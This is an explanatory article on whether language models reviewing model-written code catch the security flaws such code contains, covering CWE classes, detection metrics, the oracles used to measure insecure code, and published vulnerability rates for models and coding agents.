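# Language-model vulnerability detection on code written by language models

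## What does it mean for a model to review code that a model wrote?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text, including source code, and produces new text in reply to a request. Software developers use these models to write code and also to check code for security flaws, which researchers call vulnerability detection. When a model wrote the code, the value of the check depends on whether the checking model detects the kinds of mistakes that models make.

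Models now commonly review code that other models or the same model wrote. AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the code changes proposed on GitHub, a code-hosting site, in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). GitHub's model-based reviewer, Copilot code review, accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site that March, by the company's count in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

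### Vulnerabilities and the CWE catalogue

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can use to break the security of the system, for instance to read private data, alter it or take the service offline. Most bugs, such as one that makes a page print the wrong date, don't let an attacker do any of this.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public, numbered catalogue of the types of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. The American non-profit MITRE maintains it, and MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports 956 weaknesses in version 5.0, released in October. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. A vulnerability is an exploitable flaw in an actual product. A CWE number therefore identifies a type of mistake, and a faulty line in a particular program is an instance of that type. The entries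 form a hierarchy, from very abstract "pillars", such as improper access control, to variants specific to one language or technology.

A vulnerability class is a type of vulnerability, usually identified by one CWE number or a family of related numbers. (MITRE uses "class" more narrowly, for one level of its hierarchy.) Classes in the catalogue can differ widely, as two examples show.

Injection is the class in which a program executes untrusted input as a command, query or script. The best-known member is SQL injection, CWE-89. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and the trouble starts when a program builds a query by joining strings. These lines, adapted from an example in MITRE's *CWE-89*, look up an item that belongs to the logged-in user:

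```python
query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user +
         "' AND itemname = '" + item + "'")
rows = db.execute(query)
```

The program expects `item` to hold a name. Suppose a user called wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a` instead. The quotation mark after `name` closes the string early, and the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a'
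```

Because `'a'='a'` is true for every row, the query returns every item in the table, whoever owns it. The usual fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the query and the user's values separately, so the database never interprets a value as SQL.

A missing-check vulnerability consists of code that is absent, such as a permission check nobody wrote. The standard example is the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), which MITRE's *CWE-639* illustrates with an invoice page. In Python it would look roughly like this:

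```python
def show_invoice(request):
    number = int(request.params["invoice"])
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", [number])
```

The query is parameterised, so SQL injection will not work. But the function fetches any invoice whose number is in the request. Even if the website shows each customer only their own invoices, an attacker can send a different number. Adding a condition to the query that the invoice must belong to the logged-in user would fix the vulnerability.

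Both kinds of flaw matter in practice. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second and missing authorization fourth, up from ninth a year earlier.

The two flaws, however, require a reader to know different things. The injection flaw is visible in the code, where untrusted text goes into a query string, and anyone who knows the pattern can point to the line. Nothing in the invoice function looks wrong. The same three lines would be correct if the table held a public price list, so a reader has to know that invoices are private to recognize the missing check as a flaw. MITRE describes flaws that depend on "business rules" in this way as hard for automatic analysis to detect, because the code produces no clear error. By contrast, the CWE-639 entry rates static analysis (a search for flaws by fixed rules, without running the code) as highly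 effective, though it states only that the method "can find some instances". A likely reason for the discrepancy is that a tool can trace the invoice number from the web request to the database but cannot determine from that trace who may read the invoice.

Two studies can also give the same flaw different CWE numbers. MITRE files CWE-639 under "incorrect authorization" (CWE-863), but the invoice function does not check authorization at all, so a careful labeller could just as well choose "missing authorization" (CWE-862). Comparing studies by CWE family is therefore safer than comparing them by individual entry.

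### From request to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a model to let customers open their past invoices. The developer knows that customers must not see each other's invoices, but may well leave this out of the request because it would be obvious to a person.

The model that writes the code is the generator. It receives the developer's request, usually with some of the existing files, and its job is to write code that does what the developer asked for. The invoice function above does that, so a test in which a customer opens their own invoice will pass. Today the generator is often an agent, a model that can read files, run programs and correct its work over many steps, and it may check its own output before a person looks at it. GitHub's coding agent has done so since October 2025. It runs its new code through CodeQL (a static analyser), searches it for exposed passwords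 and keys, reviews its quality, and tries to fix any problems found, as described in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025).

The finished change goes into a pull request, a proposed set of edits that others can inspect before anyone merges it into the shared code. The reviewer is the model that then looks for vulnerabilities in the change. This is called self-review if the generator and reviewer are the same model, and cross-model review if they are different models.

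Reviewers always see the changed lines, but how much else they see varies. GitHub lets its reviewer explore the rest of the repository and read linked issues and pull requests. It reports that this helps with code that looks reasonable in isolation but does not fit the project's requirements. The same context could help with the invoice problem if someone wrote the requirement down.

The reviewer's instructions vary too. A general code review covers logic and maintainability as well as security, and its developers may want it to comment sparingly. GitHub adopted the maxim "Silence is better than noise" for Copilot, which makes no comment in 29% of its reviews. No comment on a pull request can therefore mean that the reviewer found nothing, or that it found signs of a problem that were too weak to report. A security review has a narrower scope. The one that GitHub (2026) added to its Copilot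 app in July scores its findings for severity and confidence, and the company tuned it to common, high-impact vulnerability classes such as injection.

*SoK*, a survey of 149 papers on the security of code models (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), identifies three tasks that researchers set reviewers: deciding whether the code is faulty, finding the faulty place, and naming the type of flaw. The choice of task affects the score. A reviewer that flags the invoice function for SQL injection answers the yes-or-no question correctly but misses the actual vulnerability. A developer who followed its advice would inspect a query that was already safe and leave the vulnerability in place.

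The last step is the decision to merge, which a person usually makes using the change, the test results and the reviewer's report. By default, Copilot only comments, and according to GitHub's documentation these reviews do not count toward the approvals a project requires. Since September, project owners have been able to make the model's approval count through a setting announced in GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). In August, GitHub (2026) had also extended automatic review to pull requests written by bots, including its own Copilot agent, so the same product can now write and review a change. Where a project requires approvals, the developer who asked Copilot for the code still cannot supply one, and GitHub requires another reviewer to approve.

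### Counting what a reviewer catches

To score a reviewer, a study needs an oracle, which is a method for deciding whether code is really vulnerable. The oracle might be a static analyser, a working attack, a proof or an expert's judgement. Suppose the oracle marks 20 of 100 code samples as vulnerable, and the reviewer flags 30, 15 of them correctly.

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes | Total |
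|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Safe | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the reviewer reports, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The miss rate is the share it doesn't report, 5 of 20, or 25%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that are correct, 15 of 30, or 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe samples that it flags, 15 of 80, or about 19%.

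Recall on its own is easy to inflate. A reviewer that flagged all 100 samples, of which 20 are vulnerable, would have a recall of 100%, but also a false-positive rate of 100% and a precision of only 20%. Precision depends on how common vulnerabilities are in the test. If a reviewer with a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of about 19% checks 1,000 samples, of which only 20 are vulnerable, it finds 15 of them but also flags about 184 safe samples, so its precision is roughly 8%. A reviewer can therefore be far more precise on a benchmark where half the code is vulnerable than on ordinary pull requests.

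If developers fix everything the reviewer catches, 5 vulnerable samples out of the original 100 get through, an escape rate of 5%. That figure assumes the reviewer's recall is the same on the code it receives as on a benchmark.

### Two ways for the failures to coincide

The central question about models that check models' code is whether the assumption fails in either of two ways. Models may often miss the same classes of vulnerability that they often write. Within a single class, a model may also have more trouble detecting the flaws it writes than other flaws.

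A reviewer's recall on a benchmark can differ from its recall on model-written code even if it detects each class of flaw equally well in both. Suppose a benchmark contains 10 injection flaws and 10 missing permission checks, and the reviewer finds 9 of the former and 6 of the latter, for an overall recall of 75%. Now suppose it reviews code from a model that rarely writes injection flaws but often forgets permission checks, so that 20 vulnerabilities comprise 2 injection flaws and 18 missing checks. At the same detection rates, the reviewer would find 12.6 of the 20 on average, a recall of 63%, because more of the flaws belong to the class it detects less well. With 18 injection flaws and 2 missing checks, its recall would be 87%, higher than on the benchmark.

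Recall can also change within a class of flaw. If the mixture stays at 2 and 18 but the reviewer finds only 30% of the missing checks in model-written code, against 60% in the benchmark, overall recall falls to 36%. The reviewer would then miss 64% of the flaws despite a benchmark recall of 75%, and breaking down the benchmark results by class would not reveal the problem.

Published scores often hide even the simpler of these effects. Wu and colleagues found that most detection studies report overall accuracy, precision and recall, and that few break their results down by CWE type.

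There is reason to expect some overlap between the flaws a model introduces when writing code and those it misses when reviewing it. A model that leaves out a permission check because it did not infer that invoices are private may fail to infer this again when it reviews the function. But the two tasks come with different instructions. The developer asked for a working page and did not mention attackers, whereas a security reviewer is told to look for them. This difference matters because a model can have learned a rule and still not apply it until someone asks.

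Both considerations appear in *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), an essay that argues for replacing most human review with review by agents. Monperrus argues that people approve long, plausible, machine-written changes because they look right and the tests pass. He proposes that an independent agent check the code instead, since the ability that lets a model write code also lets it search for vulnerability classes more systematically than a developer would. He concedes that when one model family both writes and reviews code, its blind spots in the two tasks may be correlated, and he proposes reviewers that specialise in security as the remedy. The essay offers no new experiment on this point. The proposal depends on the reviewer being independent, and only measurement can show whether a second model, or a second run of the same one, is independent enough.

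The two possibilities call for different measurements. Researchers can answer the question about classes by combining studies of the vulnerabilities models write with studies of the ones they miss, if the studies use the same class labels. The question about individual flaws needs an experiment in which two models review the same code, which contains vulnerabilities written by one of them and vulnerabilities of the same class from elsewhere. If both models do badly on the first model's flaws, those flaws are hard to spot. There is a blind spot specific to self-review only if the model that wrote the flaws does worse on them than the other model.

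## How often is model-written code insecure, and how is that measured?

Estimates of how often models write insecure code range from 13% to about 75%. Much of the spread comes from how researchers choose the coding tasks and how they decide which answers are vulnerable. An early study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2022), found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote for 89 scenarios. Later studies have used four kinds of oracle (the method for deciding whether code is vulnerable), and each misses different flaws.

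### Static analysers

A static analyser parses code into a tree of statements and expressions and compares the tree with a list of rules. Some rules apply to a single line, such as a call to an outdated hash function. Others follow data through the program. In the SQL injection example above, an analyser would mark `item` as untrusted because it comes from a user, follow it into the query string, and report a flaw when that string reaches `db.execute` without being made safe.

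This is cheap enough to repeat on thousands of samples, but an analyser detects only what someone has written a rule for.

Veracode, which sells code scanners, uses its own analyser to judge model-written code. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a benchmark of 80 tasks, five for each combination of four vulnerability classes and four programming languages. Every task has both a secure and an insecure solution.

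Analysers can miss many vulnerabilities. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared human experts' labels for model-written programs with the results of CodeQL, an analyser that GitHub's coding agent also uses. On one set of short programs, CodeQL's results matched the experts' labels 63% of the time. The share of programs rated secure was 34 percentage points higher for CodeQL than for the experts, so nearly all of CodeQL's errors were vulnerable programs that it passed. But analysers can also flag safe code, so a rate of insecure code measured with one isn't necessarily a minimum.

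### Tests that run the code

A security test runs the code and attacks it. Benchmarks that use security tests usually also include functional tests, which check that the code does what it is supposed to do.

Han, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SecReason*, give an example in which the two kinds of test can disagree. They asked a model to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix that the user supplies. The model's code rejected empty prefixes and prefixes with slashes. In simplified form:

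```python
def build_url(prefix):
    if not prefix or "/" in prefix:
        raise ValueError("invalid prefix")
    return "https://" + prefix + ".example.com/"
```

A functional test would call the function with `shop`, get `https://shop.example.com/` and pass. A security test could use `evil.com#`, which produces `https://evil.com#.example.com/`. In a web address, `#` ends the host name, so a program that opens this address contacts evil.com. The flaw is server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to a destination the attacker chooses.

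Failing a test of this kind is strong evidence that code is insecure, because the attack worked on the actual code. Passing is weaker evidence of security, because the tests may omit an attack that would work. For example, the character `?` also ends the host name, so a function that blocked `#` but allowed `?` would pass a suite that tried only `#`. Someone also has to write attacks for every task and set up an environment in which the code runs. Mou and colleagues chose not to test by running code, citing the running time and the number of test cases needed to be confident in the result.

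### Proofs by a constraint solver

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) used a constraint solver called Z3 to look for inputs that make model-written code fail. A constraint solver takes a set of logical conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist, though it can't always reach an answer. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, which develops COBALT, the analyser used in the study.

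One of their examples is a line of C that all seven of the models they tested produced in some form:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The function `malloc` reserves a given number of bytes of memory. An integer usually takes 4 bytes, so the program requests 4*n* bytes to store *n* integers. If the multiplication uses unsigned 32-bit numbers, results above 2³² − 1 wrap around, starting again from zero.

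COBALT first finds the line by its pattern. It then writes the danger as a condition for Z3, namely that 4*n* is smaller than *n* in 32-bit arithmetic. In ordinary arithmetic, four times a positive number is never smaller than the number itself, so any solution must involve wrapping. Z3 treats *n* as free to take any 32-bit value and returns one that works, which is called a witness:

- *n* = 2³⁰ + 1 = 1,073,741,825
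- 4*n* = 2³² + 4 = 4,294,967,300
- after wrapping, 4*n* = 4

The program therefore reserves 4 bytes, enough for one integer, and then tries to store more than a billion. The second integer already falls outside the reserved memory and can overwrite other data. (The condition doesn't cover every overflow. With *n* = 2³¹ − 1 the product wraps to 4,294,967,292, which is larger than *n*. One witness is enough to show that the line can fail, though.) A programmer can prevent the problem by checking the size first:

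```c
if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)) return NULL;
```

The arithmetic is certain, but the line is not a vulnerability unless an attacker can choose *n*. Z3 can pick any value because the condition places no limit on *n*, but the rest of the program may limit it. If every caller asks for at most 1,000 integers, for example, *n* can never reach the witness value. Blain and Noiseux acknowledge that the line is dangerous only where nothing bounds *n*, yet they still describe a witness as proof that the code is exploitable.

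The product must also wrap on the machine that runs the code. On a typical 64-bit system, `sizeof` yields a 64-bit number, so C performs the whole multiplication in 64 bits, and no positive 32-bit value of *n* can make the product wrap. The witness then gives 4,294,967,300. The program requests about 4.3 gigabytes and either gets them or receives an error, which it still needs to handle.

Blain and Noiseux also ran the code behind seven findings they had selected, and six produced a fault. Four of the six were memory errors in C, detected with AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature that stops a program when it misuses memory. In the other two, they recovered a weakly protected password and extracted a test database through SQL injection. These runs show that the code fails on a bad input, but not that an attacker could deliver such an input to a real application, because the researchers wrote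 the surrounding test programs and supplied the inputs themselves.

COBALT's pattern search must also recognise a line as risky before the Z3 solver receives a condition to solve. For the invoice function, a person would have to supply the condition that customers may read only their own invoices.

### Language models as judges

A researcher can also use a language model to check whether a program is vulnerable. The model might detect flaws that no rule or test covers, such as a missing permission check on invoices if it infers that they are private. But the measurement is then circular, because the same kind of system writes the code and judges it.

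Suppose 40 of 100 programs are vulnerable and the judge model flags 30 of them, with no false alarms. The measured rate is then 30%, below the true rate of 40%. If the judge missed the other 10 because models in general miss such flaws, a second model is unlikely to find them either.

The error is more serious when the same judge provides the labels for a study of code review. Suppose the code contains 40 vulnerabilities and the judge recognises 30 of them. A model reviewer that tends to miss the same vulnerabilities as the judge catches 28 of those 30 and none of the other 10. Its measured recall is 93% (28 of 30), but its true recall is 70% (28 of 40). The study doesn't count the vulnerabilities that both models miss, which are the ones that would go undetected when models write and review the code.

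Mou and colleagues' benchmark, CoV-Eval, uses a judge of this kind. In its main task, 20 models complete 324 unfinished C and Python programs. The researchers took 54 of these from the Copilot study and had GPT-4o write the other 270 as more complex variants. They made the judge, VC-Judge, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on vulnerable and safe programs, including 216 written by models and labelled by three master's students.

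Each task targets a known vulnerability class, and the researchers tell VC-Judge which one to look for. This is easier than checking for every class, as a reviewer must, but it means that a program can count as secure while containing a different flaw.

Mou and colleagues compared several oracles with human experts. On completions of the original 54 tasks, the results were:

| Oracle | Agreement with experts | Share rated secure, compared with experts |
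|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 63% | 34 points higher |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, without the extra training | 57% | 17 points higher |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 13 points lower |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 13 points lower |
| VC-Judge | 78% | 1 point higher |

VC-Judge agreed with the experts on 74% of the programs for the more complex tasks, and its overall security rate for them was 6 points too high. It agreed on 78% of the programs in which models had tried to repair a flaw, and its overall rate for those was 4 points too low.

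At 78% agreement, VC-Judge gives more than one program in five the wrong label. The overall rate is almost right because the errors cancel. The published percentages imply that about 12% of all programs were vulnerable ones that VC-Judge passed and about 10% were safe ones that it flagged. GPT-4 Turbo's rate on the complex tasks matched the experts' exactly, even though it disagreed with them on 28% of the programs. The errors may not cancel like this for another generator or within a single vulnerability class.

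The 78% on the original tasks may also be somewhat too high. The percentages fit a sample of 216 programs, which is also the number of student-labelled programs in the training data. If these are the same programs, VC-Judge was tested on examples it was trained on. Its similar agreement on the other two sets suggests that any inflation was modest.

The check does not test for this circularity. VC-Judge is derived from Llama 3 8B Instruct and scored that model's code along with other models' code. But when Mou and colleagues compared human and model verdicts for each generator, they used four models from other families: Mistral, Qwen, ChatGLM and InternLM. The comparison therefore could not reveal a tendency to overlook flaws in Llama's code. False alarms can also hide the effect of a shared blind spot. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both rated fewer programs secure than the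 experts did, but they may still have missed some vulnerable ones.

### The published rates

VC-Judge classified between 21% and 44% of the completed programs in CoV-Eval as vulnerable, depending on which model wrote them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and many are small.

"Broken by Default" reports a higher figure, with COBALT flagging 55.8% of 3,500 samples. Blain and Noiseux gave seven models the same 500 prompts, 100 in each of five areas: memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. Rates ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The Z3 solver produced witnesses for only 1,055 samples, or 30% of the total, although the paper's title calls it a formal verification study. COBALT flagged the other 900 or so because they matched a pattern, as any static analyser might.

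Before testing a method to prevent vulnerable code, Han and colleagues measured how often six open-weight models (which anyone can download) write it. They used 173 tasks from two benchmarks and counted an answer as insecure if it passed the functional tests but failed at least one security test. Between 13.2% and 35.6% of working answers were insecure on CWEval, and between 42.6% and 61.3% were insecure on SecCodeBench.

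*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study of frontier models by the researcher Ilya Kabanov. Checkmarx, another company that sells security tools, paid for the study but said that it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 tasks from two benchmarks. CyberSecEval consists of short snippets, while SusVibes places the model in an open-source project and builds each task around a vulnerability that the project once had. The models produced working code for 83% to 95% of tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task targeted. Roughly two thirds to three quarters of the working answers were therefore vulnerable.

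Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (summer 2026) gave an average pass rate of 56%, meaning that the company's analyser found a flaw in 44% of tasks. The average was 55% in Veracode's first report, a year earlier. Of the 11 new models tested for the summer edition, GPT-5.5 did best, at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. The prompts gave no guidance about security.

The average rose to 62% in October, which Veracode (2026) called the first meaningful gain since 2025. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score at 73%, which the company described as a record, up from 68%. However, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 on its 80-task benchmark the previous November. Compared with those results, the best score rose by one point in a year.

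The rise in the average is also hard to interpret because Veracode compared 18 models in October with a different set of 11 in July. Newer and stronger entrants could account for part of the gain, as Vonk (2026) notes in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. Vonk also found that the figures are inconsistent. The 18 individual scores do average 62%, but the four vulnerability classes average 50% and the four languages 53%. Veracode describes the benchmark as having the same number of tasks in each class, in which case the class average should equal the overall one. The summer figures have the same problem, with a class average of 49% against a headline of 56%. Veracode may have calculated the breakdowns over a larger group of models or weighted the tasks differently.

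| Study | Tasks and models | Oracle | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | 324 tasks, 20 models | Language model (VC-Judge) | 21–44% of all answers |
| Blain and Noiseux | 500 tasks, 7 models | Solver and pattern matching | 55.8% of all answers |
| Han and colleagues, CWEval | 97 tasks, 6 models | Security tests | 13.2–35.6% of working answers |
| Han and colleagues, SecCodeBench | 76 tasks, 6 models | Security tests | 42.6–61.3% of working answers |
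| Kabanov, in Lagonsin | 200 tasks, 4 models | Checks for each task's intended flaw | About 67–75% of working answers |
| Veracode, summer 2026 | 80 tasks, 11 models | Static analyser | 44% of all answers |
| Veracode's October update, in Vonk | 18 models | Static analyser | 38% of all answers |

### Why the rates differ

The measured rate of insecure code depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Han and colleagues tested six models on CWEval and SecCodeBench, using the same definition of insecure code for both, and every model's rate was 25 to 35 points higher on SecCodeBench. The gap between the best and worst models was smaller, at 22 points on CWEval and 19 on SecCodeBench.

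All of these studies use tasks that give the model an opportunity to write a vulnerability, and some deliberately select tasks for this. When Mou and colleagues generated their more complex tasks, about 40% of the drafts already contained protective code such as input checks. They discarded these and had GPT-4o estimate whether the intended vulnerability was likely to appear in the rest. Selecting tasks this way helps compare models, because a task that every model gets right doesn't show how they differ. But it also means that none of the studies' rates estimates the share of ordinary code changes that are vulnerable. If one change in ten offered such an opportunity, and the model wrote a flaw in 44% of those cases, about 4% of changes would be vulnerable.

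The reported rate also depends on what a study counts. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and produces 50 working answers, 30 of which are vulnerable. Of the 50 answers that don't work, 10 are vulnerable. A study could correctly report that 40% of all answers are vulnerable, that 60% of working answers are vulnerable, or that 80% of tasks lack an answer that is both working and secure. Code that doesn't work can easily avoid vulnerabilities by leaving out risky steps, such as querying a database, so counting it tends to make a weak model look safer. Veracode reports that nearly all the code it tests is syntactically valid, but valid code may still fail to do what the prompt asked.

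The choice of oracle can change the measured security rate. On the original CoV-Eval tasks, CodeQL gave a security rate 34 points higher than the experts' rate, and GPT-4 Turbo gave one 13 points lower. Two research groups could therefore publish rates 47 points apart for the same programs if one used CodeQL and the other used GPT-4 Turbo.

Differences in model age, such as between GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-6-Sol (2026), do not seem to explain why the rates vary between studies. Newer models are better at writing code that works. Kabanov's four frontier models solved 83% to 95% of tasks, against 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But his study, which includes some of the newest models in the table, has the highest rate of vulnerable code. GPT-5.5 was tested in both his study and Veracode's summer report. Veracode's analyser passed 68% of its answers, while in Kabanov's tests no model wrote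 code that was both working and secure for more than 36% of tasks unless it took extra security steps.

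## Which vulnerability classes do models tend to write?

The rate at which models write vulnerable code varies far more between vulnerability classes than between models. In Veracode's summer 2026 report, the best model scored fewer than 20 points above those that scored about 50%. Average pass rates by class were 83% for SQL injection and 87% for cryptographic algorithms, but 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. Blain and Noiseux also found large differences between their five areas. The table gives both sets of results as the share of tasks with a flaw.

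| Study | Class or area | What goes wrong | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | Log injection (CWE-117) | Untrusted text goes into a log, where a line break lets an attacker forge an entry | 88% |
| Veracode | Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | Untrusted text goes into a web page, and visitors' browsers run it as a script | 85% |
| Veracode | SQL injection (CWE-89) | Untrusted text changes a database query | 17% |
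| Veracode | Insecure cryptographic algorithm (CWE-327) | The program relies on a broken or outdated algorithm | 13% |
| Blain and Noiseux | Integer arithmetic (CWE-190, 195) | A result is too large for its number type, or a conversion changes its value | 87% |
| Blain and Noiseux | Memory allocation (CWE-131, 190) | The program reserves too little memory for its data | 67% |
| Blain and Noiseux | Input handling (CWE-89, 22, 78) | Untrusted text changes a query, a file path or a system command | 56% |
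| Blain and Noiseux | Authentication (CWE-916) | The program stores passwords in a form that attackers can guess quickly | 44% |
| Blain and Noiseux | Cryptography (CWE-327, 330) | The program uses a weak algorithm or predictable random numbers | 25% |

The 56% rate for input handling is consistent with the 17% rate for SQL injection because the input-handling category also includes file paths and system commands. Blain and Noiseux do not report the three separately. Their rates for integers and memory mostly reflect missing guards, which an attacker cannot always exploit.

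Blain and Noiseux tested mostly older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. Veracode's summer leaderboard included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Underhill (2026) in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. But the class rates probably cover older models too, because Veracode's averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose models can't combine to give its overall average of 56%. The breakdowns therefore seem to come from a larger pool, perhaps the more than 100 models the company has tested over the years, which would also help explain why no class rate moved by more than a point between spring and summer.

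Veracode attributes the split between classes to data flow. The company argues that a model can learn to avoid building queries by joining strings because the pattern is local, while preventing cross-site scripting requires following user input through several functions or files. This explanation fits the benchmark poorly, since the model completes a single function in each task. Veracode also blames training data, but that data contains many queries built by joining strings, and models still usually avoid SQL injection.

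A simpler explanation is that the classes differ in whether the ordinary way of writing the code is safe. Parameterised queries are common and safe for any value, so a model can write them without tracing where the value came from. Writing a value straight into a log is equally common, but it is safe only if the value is trusted or the program removes line breaks first. Java is a partial exception. Its average pass rate was about 30%, against 63% for Python, and Veracode found that many models did much worse in Java even on SQL injection. The company suspects that the models reproduce old Java code written before modern safeguards.

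### Flaws in whole applications

Tests of single functions measure the flaws that their designers had in mind. A whole application can also lack a protection that nobody mentioned.

In December 2025 Tenzai, which makes a product for finding vulnerabilities, tested five coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Replit and Devin. Each built the same three applications from identical prompts. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications, but no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting.

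Many of the flaws involved rules that the agents had to infer. The agents handled basic authorisation well but did worse as the rules became more complex. Improper authorisation in the applications' APIs was among the most common problems. When a prompt didn't say that the quantity in a shop order must be positive, four of the five agents allowed orders with negative quantities. Three allowed products with a negative price.

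One test included a feature prone to server-side request forgery, the flaw in the `build_url` example above, and all five agents introduced the flaw. Tenzai was most concerned about missing security controls, which the agents almost never tried to add.

The 69 vulnerabilities are only those that Tenzai's own product could find, and the test covered only three application designs. The test therefore gives a better idea of which kinds of flaw agents write than of how often they write them.

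*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) found similar omissions with newer models. The researchers had Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, build a web application with logins, file uploads and an administrator area. Each agent built it three times in each of two frameworks, FastAPI and Next.js, and the researchers ran 33 tests on each of the 12 applications. None of the applications limited repeated login attempts or sent the three security headers the tests checked for. Only three rejected weak passwords.

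The prompts did state some access rules, for instance that users should see only their own jobs. On the 25 tests of stated requirements, the FastAPI applications scored 92% to 96%. So agents can write a permission check when asked, and the developer in the invoice example might have avoided the flaw by asking for one, even if the need seemed obvious. But asking was not always enough. The Next.js applications averaged 73% to 75%, and their controls on administrator access failed in some runs.

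In Blain and Noiseux's study, COBALT flagged 44% of the authentication samples from older models. Ong and Vikati's results also suggest that this rate may be out of date. Every Claude Code session in their study stored passwords with bcrypt, a method designed to make guessing slow. Codex used PBKDF2 and scrypt, which Ong and Vikati also judged sound.

### The dispute over cross-site scripting

Veracode's analyser found a flaw in 85% of the tasks designed to allow cross-site scripting, while Tenzai found no exploitable case in 15 applications. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. If a third of such applications had an exploitable flaw, independently of one another, a sample of 15 would contain none only about 0.2% of the time. But the sample is too small to show that the flaw is very rare, because even if one application in ten had it, about a fifth of such samples would contain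 none.

The framework is a more likely explanation. This function builds part of a web page by joining strings:

```python
def greeting(name):
    return "<h1>Hello, " + name + "</h1>"
```

Suppose a user enters a name containing `<script>` and some code. If the site later shows that name to other visitors, their browsers run the code. Now consider the same greeting in React, a widely used framework for building web pages:

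```jsx
function Greeting({ name }) {
  return <h1>Hello, {name}</h1>;
}
```

React escapes the name before inserting it. For example, it replaces `<` with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as an ordinary character. So only the Python function is vulnerable, even though neither function checks its input.

Tenzai's applications seem to have benefited from this. According to an abstract for a talk on the test at AppSec Day Israel (2026), the agents' code often did not sanitise input but used front-end frameworks properly, which kept cross-site scripting from becoming exploitable. Ong and Vikati found a similar effect for other flaws, and attribute about half of the gap between FastAPI and Next.js to six tests in which FastAPI's built-in features provide the protection automatically.

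The two tests also differ in that Veracode counts its analyser's flags, while Tenzai counted working exploits. Neither company ran the same tasks with and without a framework that escapes output, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the framework.

Ong and Vikati also scanned their 12 applications with static analysers, including Semgrep and Bandit, and got no findings. Whole applications may contain few injection patterns, exploitable or not, but these had few web pages in which cross-site scripting could occur, because the prompts asked mainly for endpoints that return data. The analysers may also have missed flaws. On 250 samples from an earlier round of Blain and Noiseux's study, Semgrep flagged 6.4% and Bandit 2%, while COBALT flagged 64.8%.

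The most plausible reading is that models often leave out the step that prevents cross-site scripting, but modern frameworks often supply it. The risk remains in code that builds pages by joining strings or turns the protection off with a feature such as React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`.

Code that models write inside a larger project can still be vulnerable. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2026) introduced SusVibes, the benchmark of tasks in open-source projects that Kabanov later used. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of the 186 tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were secure, so about four fifths of the working solutions were vulnerable. A framework can help only with the vulnerability classes for which it has a safe default, and it has none for application-specific access rules, such as who may read an invoice.

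### Comparison with human-written code

A vulnerability class might be common in model-written code only because it is common in all code. To check for this, researchers have compared human and model solutions to the same tasks.

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took about 507,000 Python and Java functions from open-source projects. They had three models write their own version of each function from its written description, then scanned the human and model code with Semgrep. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, added about 280,000 functions in C. The Python and Java vulnerability counts are the same in both papers, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

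The table shows the number of findings for some of the classes. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B for C.

| Language and class | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: system command injection (CWE-78) | 2,243 | 13,419 | 10,908 | 7,318 |
| Python: unsafe XML parsing (CWE-611) | 267 | 4,587 | 6,372 | 3,521 |
| Python: SQL injection (CWE-89) | 1,152 | 1,294 | 1,305 | 1,179 |
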